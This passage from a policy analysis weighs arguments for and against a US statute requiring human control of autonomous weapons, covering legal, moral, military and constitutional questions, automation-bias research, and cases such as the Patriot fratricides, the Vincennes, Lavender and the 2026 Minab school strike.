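Many military lawyers disagree. In *Out of the loop*, the question is whether a weapon complies with the rules that states have already accepted. Cherry (2021) concludes that the existing law of armed conflict, together with "responsible state policy and practice", is enough. Schmitt (2013), quoted by Human Rights Watch, observed that "not every battlespace contains civilians". A torpedo hunting submarines in the middle of an ocean, for example, does not need to read body language to identify civilians.

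Human Rights Watch replied that militaries don't use weapons only where they are harmless. Even generally responsible armies used cluster munitions widely in populated areas, although defenders of the weapons used to argue that an army could lawfully fire them at a target in an empty desert. Cherry's conclusion also depends on policy staying responsible, and supporters of a statute don't trust a directive to guarantee that.

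The claim about what machines cannot do is less convincing than it was in 2015 because software has become much better at interpreting speech and images. Congress would be unwise to base a law on the assumption that it won't improve further. The ICRC's version of the argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the machine's skill. It holds that the law's duties fall on people, who must make the legal judgment themselves.

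A commander can make that judgment in advance if the facts are unlikely to change before the weapon strikes. That assumption is reasonable for a weapon that searches empty desert for an hour, but not for one that searches a town for a week. The argument therefore supports limiting where and how long a weapon operates more clearly than it supports requiring a person to approve each shot. In 2021 the ICRC recommended that governments adopt such limits and ban autonomous weapons too unpredictable for their users to understand.

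### Whether an accurate strike can still wrong its target

Better software would not resolve the objections of many religious supporters. Pope Leo XIV wrote in his first encyclical, released on May 25, that the decision to use lethal force must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). The faith leaders wrote that everyone targeted by a weapon is someone's parent, child, neighbor or loved one, and that machines do not understand this.

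The argument's premise is that respect for people, even enemies, requires that whoever decides to kill them can grasp what a life is worth. Software cannot do that, so using it to choose whom to kill wrongs that person even if the target is lawful and the strike is accurate.

Sparrow developed a version of this argument in *Robots and respect* (2016). A reply, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the contrast with accepted weapons is illusory. A gunner who shells a hillside at night knows nothing about the people on it. If shelling them does not wrong them, it is hard to see why using an autonomous weapon would.

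A defender of the dignity argument can answer that somebody at least decided to shell that hillside, whereas nobody decides that a particular person should die when software searches a city for people who look like fighters. The answer is less persuasive for a weapon that searches for rocket launchers, because the commander has decided to destroy launchers and accepts that their crews may die. The ICRC made a similar distinction in 2021, when it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people but only restricting those that target objects.

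Accuracy poses a harder problem. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than human soldiers would in the same battles, a rule based on dignity would lead to more civilian deaths. Some supporters would accept that, just as opponents of torture reject it even when it might save people. Others will think that a civilian's main interest is in surviving. Congress will face this moral choice only if machines do make fewer mistakes than people.

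### Soldiers who can refuse

A government that wants to fire on its own citizens needs people to pull the triggers, and they may refuse. American troops have a duty to disobey clearly illegal orders, but an autonomous weapon does what its software makes it do. Human Rights Watch warned in 2015 that repressive governments could use such weapons against their own people.

The Independent notes that Slotkin took part in a video encouraging members of the military to refuse "illegal orders", which angered the Trump administration. Her office argues for the AI Guardrails Act on grounds of accountability rather than refusal, but the two ideas are compatible.

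Soldiers' refusal to follow orders is an unreliable protection. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army court-martialed him, and his troops went without him. Stopping a determined government takes many refusals, so the number of people an attack requires matters. A large operation needs many willing operators if a person has to approve each strike, but a few loyal people might control hundreds of weapons if they only supervise.

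A statute requiring human approval could offer some protection even against a President who would ignore it to massacre citizens, because it would shape what the military buys years beforehand. If the military's drones cannot fire without an operator's approval, someone has to modify them first, which takes time and might alert others. The protection is weak if a software update can remove the approval step overnight. A ban on autonomous lethal force inside the United States would address the fear of such a massacre more directly than a rule written for foreign wars.

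### Taking the question out of contract talks

The faith leaders wrote that elected representatives should decide when a machine may kill, not "a defense contractor, a technology executive, or a Cabinet secretary acting unilaterally". Castro argued in February that everyone will treat a guardrail as negotiable if contract pressure can remove it. He predicted that some companies would leave the federal market to keep their safeguards, while others would weaken theirs to stay eligible.

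If a statute clearly required human control of weapons, a company could sign an "any lawful use" contract without agreeing to unsupervised killing. The Pentagon would be following limits set by Congress rather than a vendor's usage policy, which would meet the administration's complaint about unelected executives setting those limits.

A vague statute would settle much less than a precise one. If Congress requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a company and the Pentagon can still disagree about what is appropriate. A company may also want a stricter limit than the law's because it thinks its own model is unreliable, which was the reason Anthropic gave.

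### Whether a law would add anything

The Pentagon says it already does what supporters of a statute want. Its spokesman Sean Parnell wrote in February that it did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", The Independent reported. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command responsible for the Middle East, said of AI in the Iran war that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

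Cooper went further than the written policy. The directive's two senior reviews, which War on the Rocks says use "a simple checklist", take place before any attack and do not put a person in the loop during it. Parnell's phrase is also looser than Cooper's, because a commander who launches a weapon and then walks away has still been involved.

A law requiring people to make the final decision would significantly burden the Pentagon only if it expects exceptions, and in that case the law would not be redundant. The Pentagon could fairly answer that a good practice with room for exceptions is better than a rigid rule. That is a serious argument for flexibility, but in making it the Pentagon would concede that the law would change something.

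The objection that a statute would be redundant is much stronger against the weaker proposals. The Senate committee would enact the directive's own phrase, which would mainly make that phrase harder to remove. One expert told Small Wars Journal that codifying the directive was necessary but insufficient, and that Congress needed more specific terms to make oversight "meaningful rather than ceremonial".

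Amnesty International USA is skeptical for a different reason. It rejects the idea that a "purported 'human in the loop'" can at present prevent the devastation that AI-accelerated targeting causes, and it worries that such fixes make the technology seem normal. ARI and its allies tried to anticipate this criticism by asking Congress to give operators enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment instead of rubber-stamping a machine's recommendation.

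### Making a statute bite

Courts are unlikely to enforce a law on lethal force. The D.C. Circuit dismissed a suit over a 1998 missile strike on a Sudanese factory and, in 2017, another over a drone strike in Yemen. It considered such targeting decisions a matter for the elected branches. Individual members of Congress usually cannot sue either. Supporters of such a law therefore need other ways to make the Pentagon comply.

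Limits on funding are probably the strongest kind of statutory limit. The Antideficiency Act makes it a crime for officials to knowingly and willfully spend money that Congress has not provided. Prosecutions are almost unheard of, but officials can also lose their jobs, and budget staff tend to take the law seriously. Representative Foushee's amendment uses a funding limit.

Reporting requirements are easier to pass but also easier to ignore. Field describes one way to enforce them. The Senate's version of this year's defense bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, and Congress could also restrict travel when a report on autonomous weapons is late.

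The Pentagon's inspector general can examine secret programs that outside plaintiffs would never hear about, but is a weak check on a defense secretary who has the President's support. The secretary may halt some of the inspector general's investigations on national security grounds, provided Congress receives notice, and President Trump fired the incumbent in January 2025.

Schiff's bill would also protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*. This would reinforce the bill's record-keeping rules. An operator who complains that her unit approves targets in two seconds needs a log to prove it, and investigators may never open the log unless someone like her comes forward. Contractors' engineers also need protection, because they may notice a dangerous software change before any officer does.

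All of these tools depend on Congress's willingness to follow up. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports that Hegseth has overseen the dismantling of efforts to reduce civilian harm in war. One was a center that Congress had written into law in 2022, but the Pentagon moved to close it in 2025.

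## The case for leaving human control to military policy

The Trump administration objects to Congress deciding in advance how much human control each weapon needs. Section 1524 of the House version of this year's defense bill would set requirements for the Pentagon's rewrite of Directive 3000.09. The White House opposed the section in July. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) says the section would require metrics for such things as the degree of "human involvement", which are "difficult to define and measure", and warns that it would slow the fielding of weapons "that will save American lives".

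The complaint about measurement has some merit, because no single number captures the difference between an operator who picks every target and one who watches a screen, ready to abort, though both are involved. But the Pentagon's own directive calls for "appropriate" human judgment, and its reviewers will struggle to apply that standard if nobody can measure involvement. Better arguments for leaving the matter to the military come from particular kinds of combat, where following a fixed rule could mean losing a battle.

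### When a person is too slow

A good example is the space-based interceptor that Emil Michael described to senators in May, which would be part of the planned Golden Dome missile shield. Its 90-second limit comes from the need to hit the missile before it releases decoys and multiple munitions, according to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026).

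An interceptor would spend most of those 90 seconds in flight. At 4 kilometers per second, for instance, it needs 75 seconds to cover 300 kilometers. That leaves 15 seconds for satellites to detect the launch, work out the missile's course and transmit it. If a person took five of those 15 seconds to approve the shot, the interceptor could reach only 280 kilometers. Each interceptor would then guard a smaller area, and the Pentagon would need roughly 15 percent more of them in orbit. Michael did not tell the senators how much of the 90 seconds he would leave for a decision.

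Congress could answer most of this with a broad enough exemption for missile defense. The directive already exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles, but an interceptor above China is not obviously defending any of those. Gillibrand's exception for local defense has a similar gap. The exemption for interceptors in the bill from Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs would probably cover Michael's example. Slotkin's bill might not apply, because it restricts lethal force and destroying an unmanned missile ordinarily kills nobody.

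A broad exemption is also risky, because software would have to distinguish an attack from a missile test or a spacecraft launch, perhaps one with a crew aboard, in the first minute and a half. A person can still decide beforehand whether to put the interceptors on automatic during a crisis. Congress could exempt the shot itself and require a senior officer to make that earlier decision.

Congress also has time to write the exemption. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, expects the program's main demonstration in the summer of 2028. He said in April that space-based interceptors may cost too much, according to Defense One's *Space-based missile defense may cost too much* (2026).

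Missile defense is an easier case than fighting between drone swarms. If two swarms meet, the side that waits for human approval may lose every exchange, and an exemption for defense would not obviously help the side that attacked first. A law that covered only force likely to kill people would not restrict most fighting between drones. It would still restrict a swarm that targeted crewed ships or aircraft, and in that case the military has a serious argument for acting without waiting for approval. But fighting at that speed could also set off the "flash wars" that Gillibrand's bill is meant to guard against.

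### When the enemy cuts the link

A weapon that needs an operator's approval stops working when the enemy jams its radio, which happens constantly in Ukraine. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that autonomous navigation raised a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At those rates, an army without the software would need about five times as many drones for the same number of hits.

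That June, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases with drones hidden in trucks. It said some drones lost their signal and continued along planned routes under software control. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* reports that both sides have used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack.

This is strong evidence that software helps when the link fails, but weaker evidence against a statute. Typically, the operator finds and selects the target on video, and the software follows it for the last stretch of the flight. The Pentagon counts such a weapon as semi-autonomous, and even Gillibrand's bill seems to allow it. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical fiber, which a radio jammer can't affect, so the operator stays in control to the end. The fiber adds weight, can snag or break, and limits the drone's range.

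The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes Ukraine's battlefield robots as "firmly under human control". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists said in November that drones able to strike targets independently had already appeared in some conflicts.

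A war in the Pacific would be a harder test of the argument. A fiber can't stretch across hundreds of kilometers of ocean, and an operator can't select a ship or a mobile launcher that nobody has found yet. If the enemy jams the link before the weapon arrives, the weapon must search alone or turn back. A law requiring approval of each strike would forbid that search, while one that limited the area, time and type of target would permit it. Jamming is therefore a good reason to reject the faith leaders' rule for attacks on ships and launchers, but a much weaker reason to leave everything to the Pentagon.

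### More weapons than operators

The Pentagon wants far more autonomous weapons. In 2025 it created the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which absorbed Replicator, a program to field huge numbers of cheap drones to counter China. Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) puts the group's original fiscal 2026 allocation at $225.9 million. The request for fiscal 2027 is nearly $55 billion, but Defense One (2026) reported in June that more than $53 billion of that depended on a reconciliation bill Congress had not approved.

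| Money for the group | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million | Allocated |
| Fiscal 2027, regular budget | Less than $2 billion | Requested |
| Fiscal 2027, reconciliation bill | More than $53 billion | Requested |
| Fiscal 2027, Senate appropriators' bill | An additional $3 billion | Committee proposal |

The Senate Appropriations Committee would provide $3 billion, MeriTalk reports. That alone would be about 13 times the 2026 allocation, but it is a small fraction of the request. The committee objects to paying for long-term programs with one-time money. It notes in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had committed only half of the money from the last reconciliation law almost a year after it passed. In mid-November neither the spending bill nor the NDAA was final, and Defense Daily's *Kaine* quotes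 Senator Tim Kaine predicting that they would "get resolved at the same time".

The choice of bill affects oversight as well as the amount of money. A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and Senate rules keep out most provisions that do not change spending or revenue. If the $53 billion were passed through reconciliation, it would probably come without new rules on human control.

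Opponents of a strict statute can argue that a military with hundreds of thousands of drones will not have enough people to direct each one. But Ukraine has fought with human pilots on a very large scale, and its defense ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small piloted drones in 2025. Approving a strike also takes less work than flying a drone. An operator who spent 20 seconds on each target could approve 180 an hour, although 20 seconds may be too little for a real decision.

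The numbers would still be a problem in a short, intense war far from home, where hundreds of targets might appear within minutes. The Pentagon could require human approval only for targets that include people and let software choose targets among missiles and empty vehicles. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican who supports the buildup, drew a different lesson from the group's growth, saying the directive "was not designed to contemplate" the pace at which the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions.

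### Keeping the rules current

Michael wants more frequent updates, which is a reason to prefer policy to law, because a defense secretary can sign a new directive in an afternoon. Congress can leave an obsolete law in place for decades, even when nobody defends it. Under a 1986 privacy law, the government could read emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, because Congress assumed that people who left messages on a server had abandoned them. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to change the rule, but the Senate never passed the bill.

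The Pentagon can act quickly, but it did not replace its 2012 directive until 2023, even though image recognition software improved greatly in that time. Congress can't always count on the yearly defense bill for corrections either, because unrelated disputes can hold it up. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that Senate Democrats blocked this year's bill in July to protest the war with Iran.

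Congress could limit the harm from outdated rules by giving its rules an end date. The rule on checking targets proposed by Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs would expire after five years. An end date removes an outdated rule by default, but it also lets a useful one lapse if Congress is deadlocked. The White House's complaint about section 1524 is a fair reason not to write measurements into law, but a weak objection to a short rule on whether software may select people as targets.

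### Whether machines would kill fewer civilians

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers. A soldier who sees a figure in a doorway may shoot because he could die if he waits. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can have it hold fire until it has better evidence, even if waiting gets it destroyed. It also can't panic or want revenge. Arkin cited an Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect.

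Arkin's argument is the most serious moral one against a statute, because if he is right, a law that kept people in charge would lead to more civilian deaths. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and prominent critic, replied that a robot's calm is of little use if its sensors and software can't identify civilians. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that emotion also restrains soldiers, some of whom spare people out of pity when they could lawfully kill them.

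Arkin's example also compares a robot with a frightened soldier in the doorway. A statute requiring human approval would usually leave the decision to an operator watching video from somewhere safer. That operator can also risk losing the machine, so much of the advantage Arkin describes comes from removing the soldier from danger. Autonomy would have to offer something more, such as better target recognition or steadier attention.

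A lower error rate might not mean fewer deaths. Suppose human operators strike 100 targets and get 5 percent wrong, or five mistaken strikes. If autonomous weapons get only 2 percent wrong but let the military strike 1,000 targets in the same time, the total rises to 20. The errors may also come in clusters, because a flaw in one program affects every weapon that runs it, whereas soldiers tend to make different mistakes.

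None of this refutes Arkin's prediction about what machines could become, but it does weaken the use of his work against legislation. He opposed a permanent ban but supported a moratorium until autonomous weapons could meet a high standard, which is close to what the Slotkin and Coons-Reed exemptions for safer weapons would allow.

### Rivals who might not hold back

The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, has said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" over military AI, Newswav reports. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. If unsupervised weapons give a large advantage, China would gain by fielding them if the United States abstained, and would avoid a loss if the United States fielded them too. An American statute would bind only the United States, so China would still have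 reason to field them.

This fear has some historical support. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that banned them. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. But the United States had given up weapons of doubtful military use, and it lost no war because of the Soviet program. Whether restraint on autonomous weapons would do as little harm to American security depends on how well the weapons work, because a rival gains little by fielding unreliable ones.

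Slotkin answered the rivalry argument at the May hearing. She said that nobody trusted the Soviet Union when arms control began, and that she was not willing to "sacrifice our values" because China would do bad things. Her point doesn't remove the military risk, but Congress has reduced such a risk before. In 1985 it barred the Air Force from testing an anti-satellite missile against objects in space unless the Soviet Union resumed its own tests. A statute on autonomous weapons could likewise suspend a limit if the President certified that a rival had fielded a particular kind of weapon. But intelligence agencies would find software harder to observe than an explosion in orbit, because drones with and without an operator may look identical.

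In May 2023, a Russian diplomat told the United Nations that many delegations put human control first but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone called the V2U could find and select targets on its own. Ukraine is at war with Russia, but its claim is consistent with the diplomat's statement.

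China's position is harder to judge. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could switch off once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would do little to restrict China. In September 2025 it paraded uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines through Beijing, but a parade can't show how autonomous they are.

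The United States has also resisted international limits. In February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign a declaration at a summit in Spain on military AI. CIGI lists Russia among the countries that refused, but Just Security says the organizers excluded Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. In late 2025, the United States and Russia opposed two resolutions in a United Nations committee, one on military AI generally and one on AI in nuclear command systems. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives the votes as 166 to 5 and 115 to 8.

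### What the United Nations talks decided

Countries had a chance to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026. The convention limits weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked governments to start by the end of 2026.

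On November 21, the conference instead agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference president, Julien Thoni, said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He expects the next two years of work to clarify which weapons countries can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

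News reports divide the blame differently. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) blames Russia for the failure. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (CNA, 2026) names the United States and Israel as well. *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* (Antena 3), a Romanian report that relies on The Guardian, says Russia stalled from the first day. It says American delegates sought wording everyone could accept but hesitated over a binding treaty, while China and Iran supported a new agreement or were open to one.

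The result supports the rivalry argument in the short term, because no treaty will bind Russia or China before 2028, and perhaps none will afterward. But American officials can't fairly blame other countries for the lack of a binding agreement when they opposed one themselves. China's reported openness to a treaty might be tactical, since it could count on Russia to block one, but a serious American proposal would have tested whether it was.

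Direct talks between the United States and China may matter more. The United States told the conference that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons that week, Antena 3 reports. A deal between the two countries would address the competition that worries Congress most, and a statute could commit the United States to its side of the deal. But a President who wants concessions from China may prefer to offer American limits in exchange, and Congress would give up that leverage if it imposed limits without a deal.

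### Congress and the commander in chief

A law requiring human control of weapons might exceed Congress's powers, even if it were wise. Article II of the Constitution makes the President commander in chief, and defenders of presidential power argue that this role includes deciding how American forces fight. Article I, however, gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise and fund armies, and to "make Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces".

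Courts usually analyze conflicts between these powers using *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized the nation's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority. Justice Robert Jackson explained in a separate opinion that a President's power depends partly on what Congress has done.

| What Congress has done | The President's power | Example |
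|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action | Strongest | Congress approves a weapon that selects its own targets |
| Neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain | The President loosens Directive 3000.09 under present law |
| Forbidden it | Weakest | The President orders unsupervised strikes despite a ban |

If Congress has forbidden an action, the President can win in court only by showing that the Constitution puts the matter outside Congress's power, which Presidents rarely manage to do. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a Navy captain liable for following an order from President Adams's administration to seize ships coming from French ports, because Congress had authorized the seizure of certain ships only when they were sailing to those ports. The Court first upheld a President's defiance of a statute in foreign affairs in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), which concerned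 passports and the recognition of foreign governments.

The President's best authority is Chief Justice Salmon Chase's opinion in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866). Chase wrote that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". A law requiring a general to attack one hill and spare another would clearly interfere with command. Congress can still limit which weapons the military buys, because that falls within its powers to raise and fund armies. Gillibrand's restrictions on developing and buying autonomous weapons therefore have a strong constitutional basis.

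A rule that a person must approve each strike comes closer to the limit of Congress's power, because it governs what commanders do in battle. But Congress already regulates conduct in battle by making war crimes punishable and writing the code of military justice. A general rule about who may decide to kill looks more like those laws than like an order to attack a hill. The President would have the strongest case against the statute in a surprise attack where the only effective weapon was one it forbade. An emergency exception would avoid most of that conflict.

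Earlier limits on weapons mostly concerned testing, development and money. In 1969 Congress restricted open-air tests of lethal chemical and biological agents. In 1993 it banned research that could lead to the production of new low-yield nuclear weapons. It repealed that ban ten years later, which shows that Congress can drop a limit it no longer wants. In 1996 Congress also limited the use of a weapon, ordering a one-year moratorium on most uses of antipersonnel mines by American forces, to begin in 1999, but it let the President waive the moratorium before it took effect. These laws are good precedents for a limit on buying autonomous weapons, but they offer less support for a rule about using them.

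Funding limits have stopped military operations as well as weapons programs. Starting August 15, 1973, Congress cut off money for combat in Indochina, and Nixon stopped bombing Cambodia.

Trump takes a broader view of his powers. When he signed last year's defense bill, he objected to provisions that withheld money until the Pentagon had carried out certain reorganizations. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (2025), he said he would treat them consistently with his "exclusive" authority as commander in chief. In July the Office of Management and Budget raised a similar objection to a House provision that would require 60 days' notice before the Pentagon changed a regional command. A President who considers a notice requirement an intrusion would probably also object to a rule about each strike.

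Courts may never settle the question, because they are reluctant to review targeting. War on the Rocks argues that Congress has to enforce its defense laws itself, through appropriations, oversight and, in extreme cases, impeachment. That favors limits on purchases over limits on use, because a President can order troops to ignore a rule during a war but can't send them a weapon the Pentagon never had the money to buy.

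## Evidence on whether human approval prevents wrongful strikes

Supporters of a law on human control expect an operator to catch a machine's mistakes, while opponents expect the operator to delay a machine that is usually right. Which view is more accurate depends on how people respond to a machine's advice. Researchers have studied this mostly outside the military.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its record justifies. An operator may follow bad advice and approve a wrong target, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgment. It can lead an operator to reject valid targets, or to fire on a hunch when the machine's data indicate she should not.

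### Experiments with cadets and the public

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, practiced five times, and then judged ten pictures with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the AI system or analyst as either extensively tested or still in testing.

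Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people who knew least about AI changed their answers 20 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

But changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, so the survey is better evidence about who defers to a machine than about who defers too much. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than chance, so most had good reason to take advice.

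Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. Those percentages are of all trials in these rounds, including ones where the AI was right. For trials where the AI was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

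The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been through extensive testing (8.5 percent of trials) than when it had not (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference.

Kahn and colleagues report much more algorithm aversion than automation bias, with cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. The true rate of aversion is probably much lower, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who keeps a correct answer after the AI confirms it has not rejected any advice. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds and got AI advice in about 44 percent of them, or roughly 520. The analysis covers 516 rounds, which suggests that it includes nearly every round with AI advice.

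The result on automation bias is more solid, but it may not apply to a real targeting cell. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An officer reviewing a list of targets sees the machine's nomination first and has no earlier answer to defend, which could make her more likely to agree. The cadets could also find the right answer by looking carefully at the picture, while real mistakes are often harder to spot. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on emergency medicine, made its simulated AI's mistakes realistic by placing them in borderline cases.

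The comparison also does not prove that training caused the difference, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. West Point selects its students, and the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

A more accurate machine can also make people worse at checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer checking software that is nearly always right is also looking for rare errors, and rare things are hard to find even without a machine's advice. In a 2005 experiment modeled on airport baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 percent of target objects when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

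### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) found that the Patriot's computer had classified the jet, based on how it was flying, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft and received none. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and fired because they believed they were defending themselves.

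The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. Their training had focused on recognizing threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms. They also couldn't see the wider picture of aircraft in the area because some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived.

Ten days later, another Patriot unit's computer wrongly identified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre writes that an officer ordered the launchers made ready while the system was in automatic mode, and it fired without a separate order, killing the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute both accidents to a combination of human and machine failures, made easier by a habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

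The crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* made nearly the opposite mistake on July 3, 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, saying the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output.

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, gives a more complicated account. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members told the captain that it was descending toward the ship, and one of them linked it to a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings during a gun battle with Iranian boats. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and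 40 seconds after first learning that the aircraft might be a threat.

The crew that shot down the airliner seem to have misread the computer more than they distrusted it, and a clearer display might have saved the plane. The Patriot crew's display was clear but wrong, and they needed more reason to doubt it. A general instruction to trust the computer, or to distrust it, would have helped in one case and done harm in the other.

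### Lavender and the disputed 20 seconds

In April 2024 the magazine *+972* published an investigation of Lavender, an Israeli system that it said rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. The article's sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and that the army relied on it heavily after a sample check found it about 90 percent accurate. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target. According to the article, reviewers mainly checked that the target was a man.

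The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that it meets the legal requirements. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required before a strike.

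Nobody outside the army can check how long reviewers took, but on either account a person approved the targets. If commanders accept weak evidence that someone is a militant, a reviewer can spend an hour on the file, apply the standard faithfully and still approve a strike on a civilian. A statute that requires approval but doesn't specify how certain the reviewer must be lets commanders set that standard.

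### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab. The monitoring group Airwars estimates that between 157 and 168 people died and has identified 123 of them as children, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The Pentagon has not formally accepted responsibility, and Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States had done it.

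The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which includes Anthropic's Claude. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* adds that Maven identified the best-placed unit for a strike and proposed munitions.

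The mistake seems to have begun long before Maven was involved. The school had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard base next door. In 2019 an analyst noted that the site had changed, but the tool holding the note was not connected to the military's database for developing targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays Los Angeles Times reporting. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected the database.

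The military has an optional procedure called target vetting for checking the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone used it for the school. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), reviewers would also have looked at the site again in the day or two before the strike. But unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones, they had little reason to doubt that it was a military site.

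Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, blame people for the strike and argue that AI might have prevented it, since an internet search would have turned up the school. But the Pentagon's investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI all contributed, according to Bloomberg's reporting in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

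Both accounts could be right. People may have put the error into the database, and officers may then have trusted a list that software had ranked and formatted. But no public evidence shows how the AI contributed, or whether a slower process without it would have caught the mistake.

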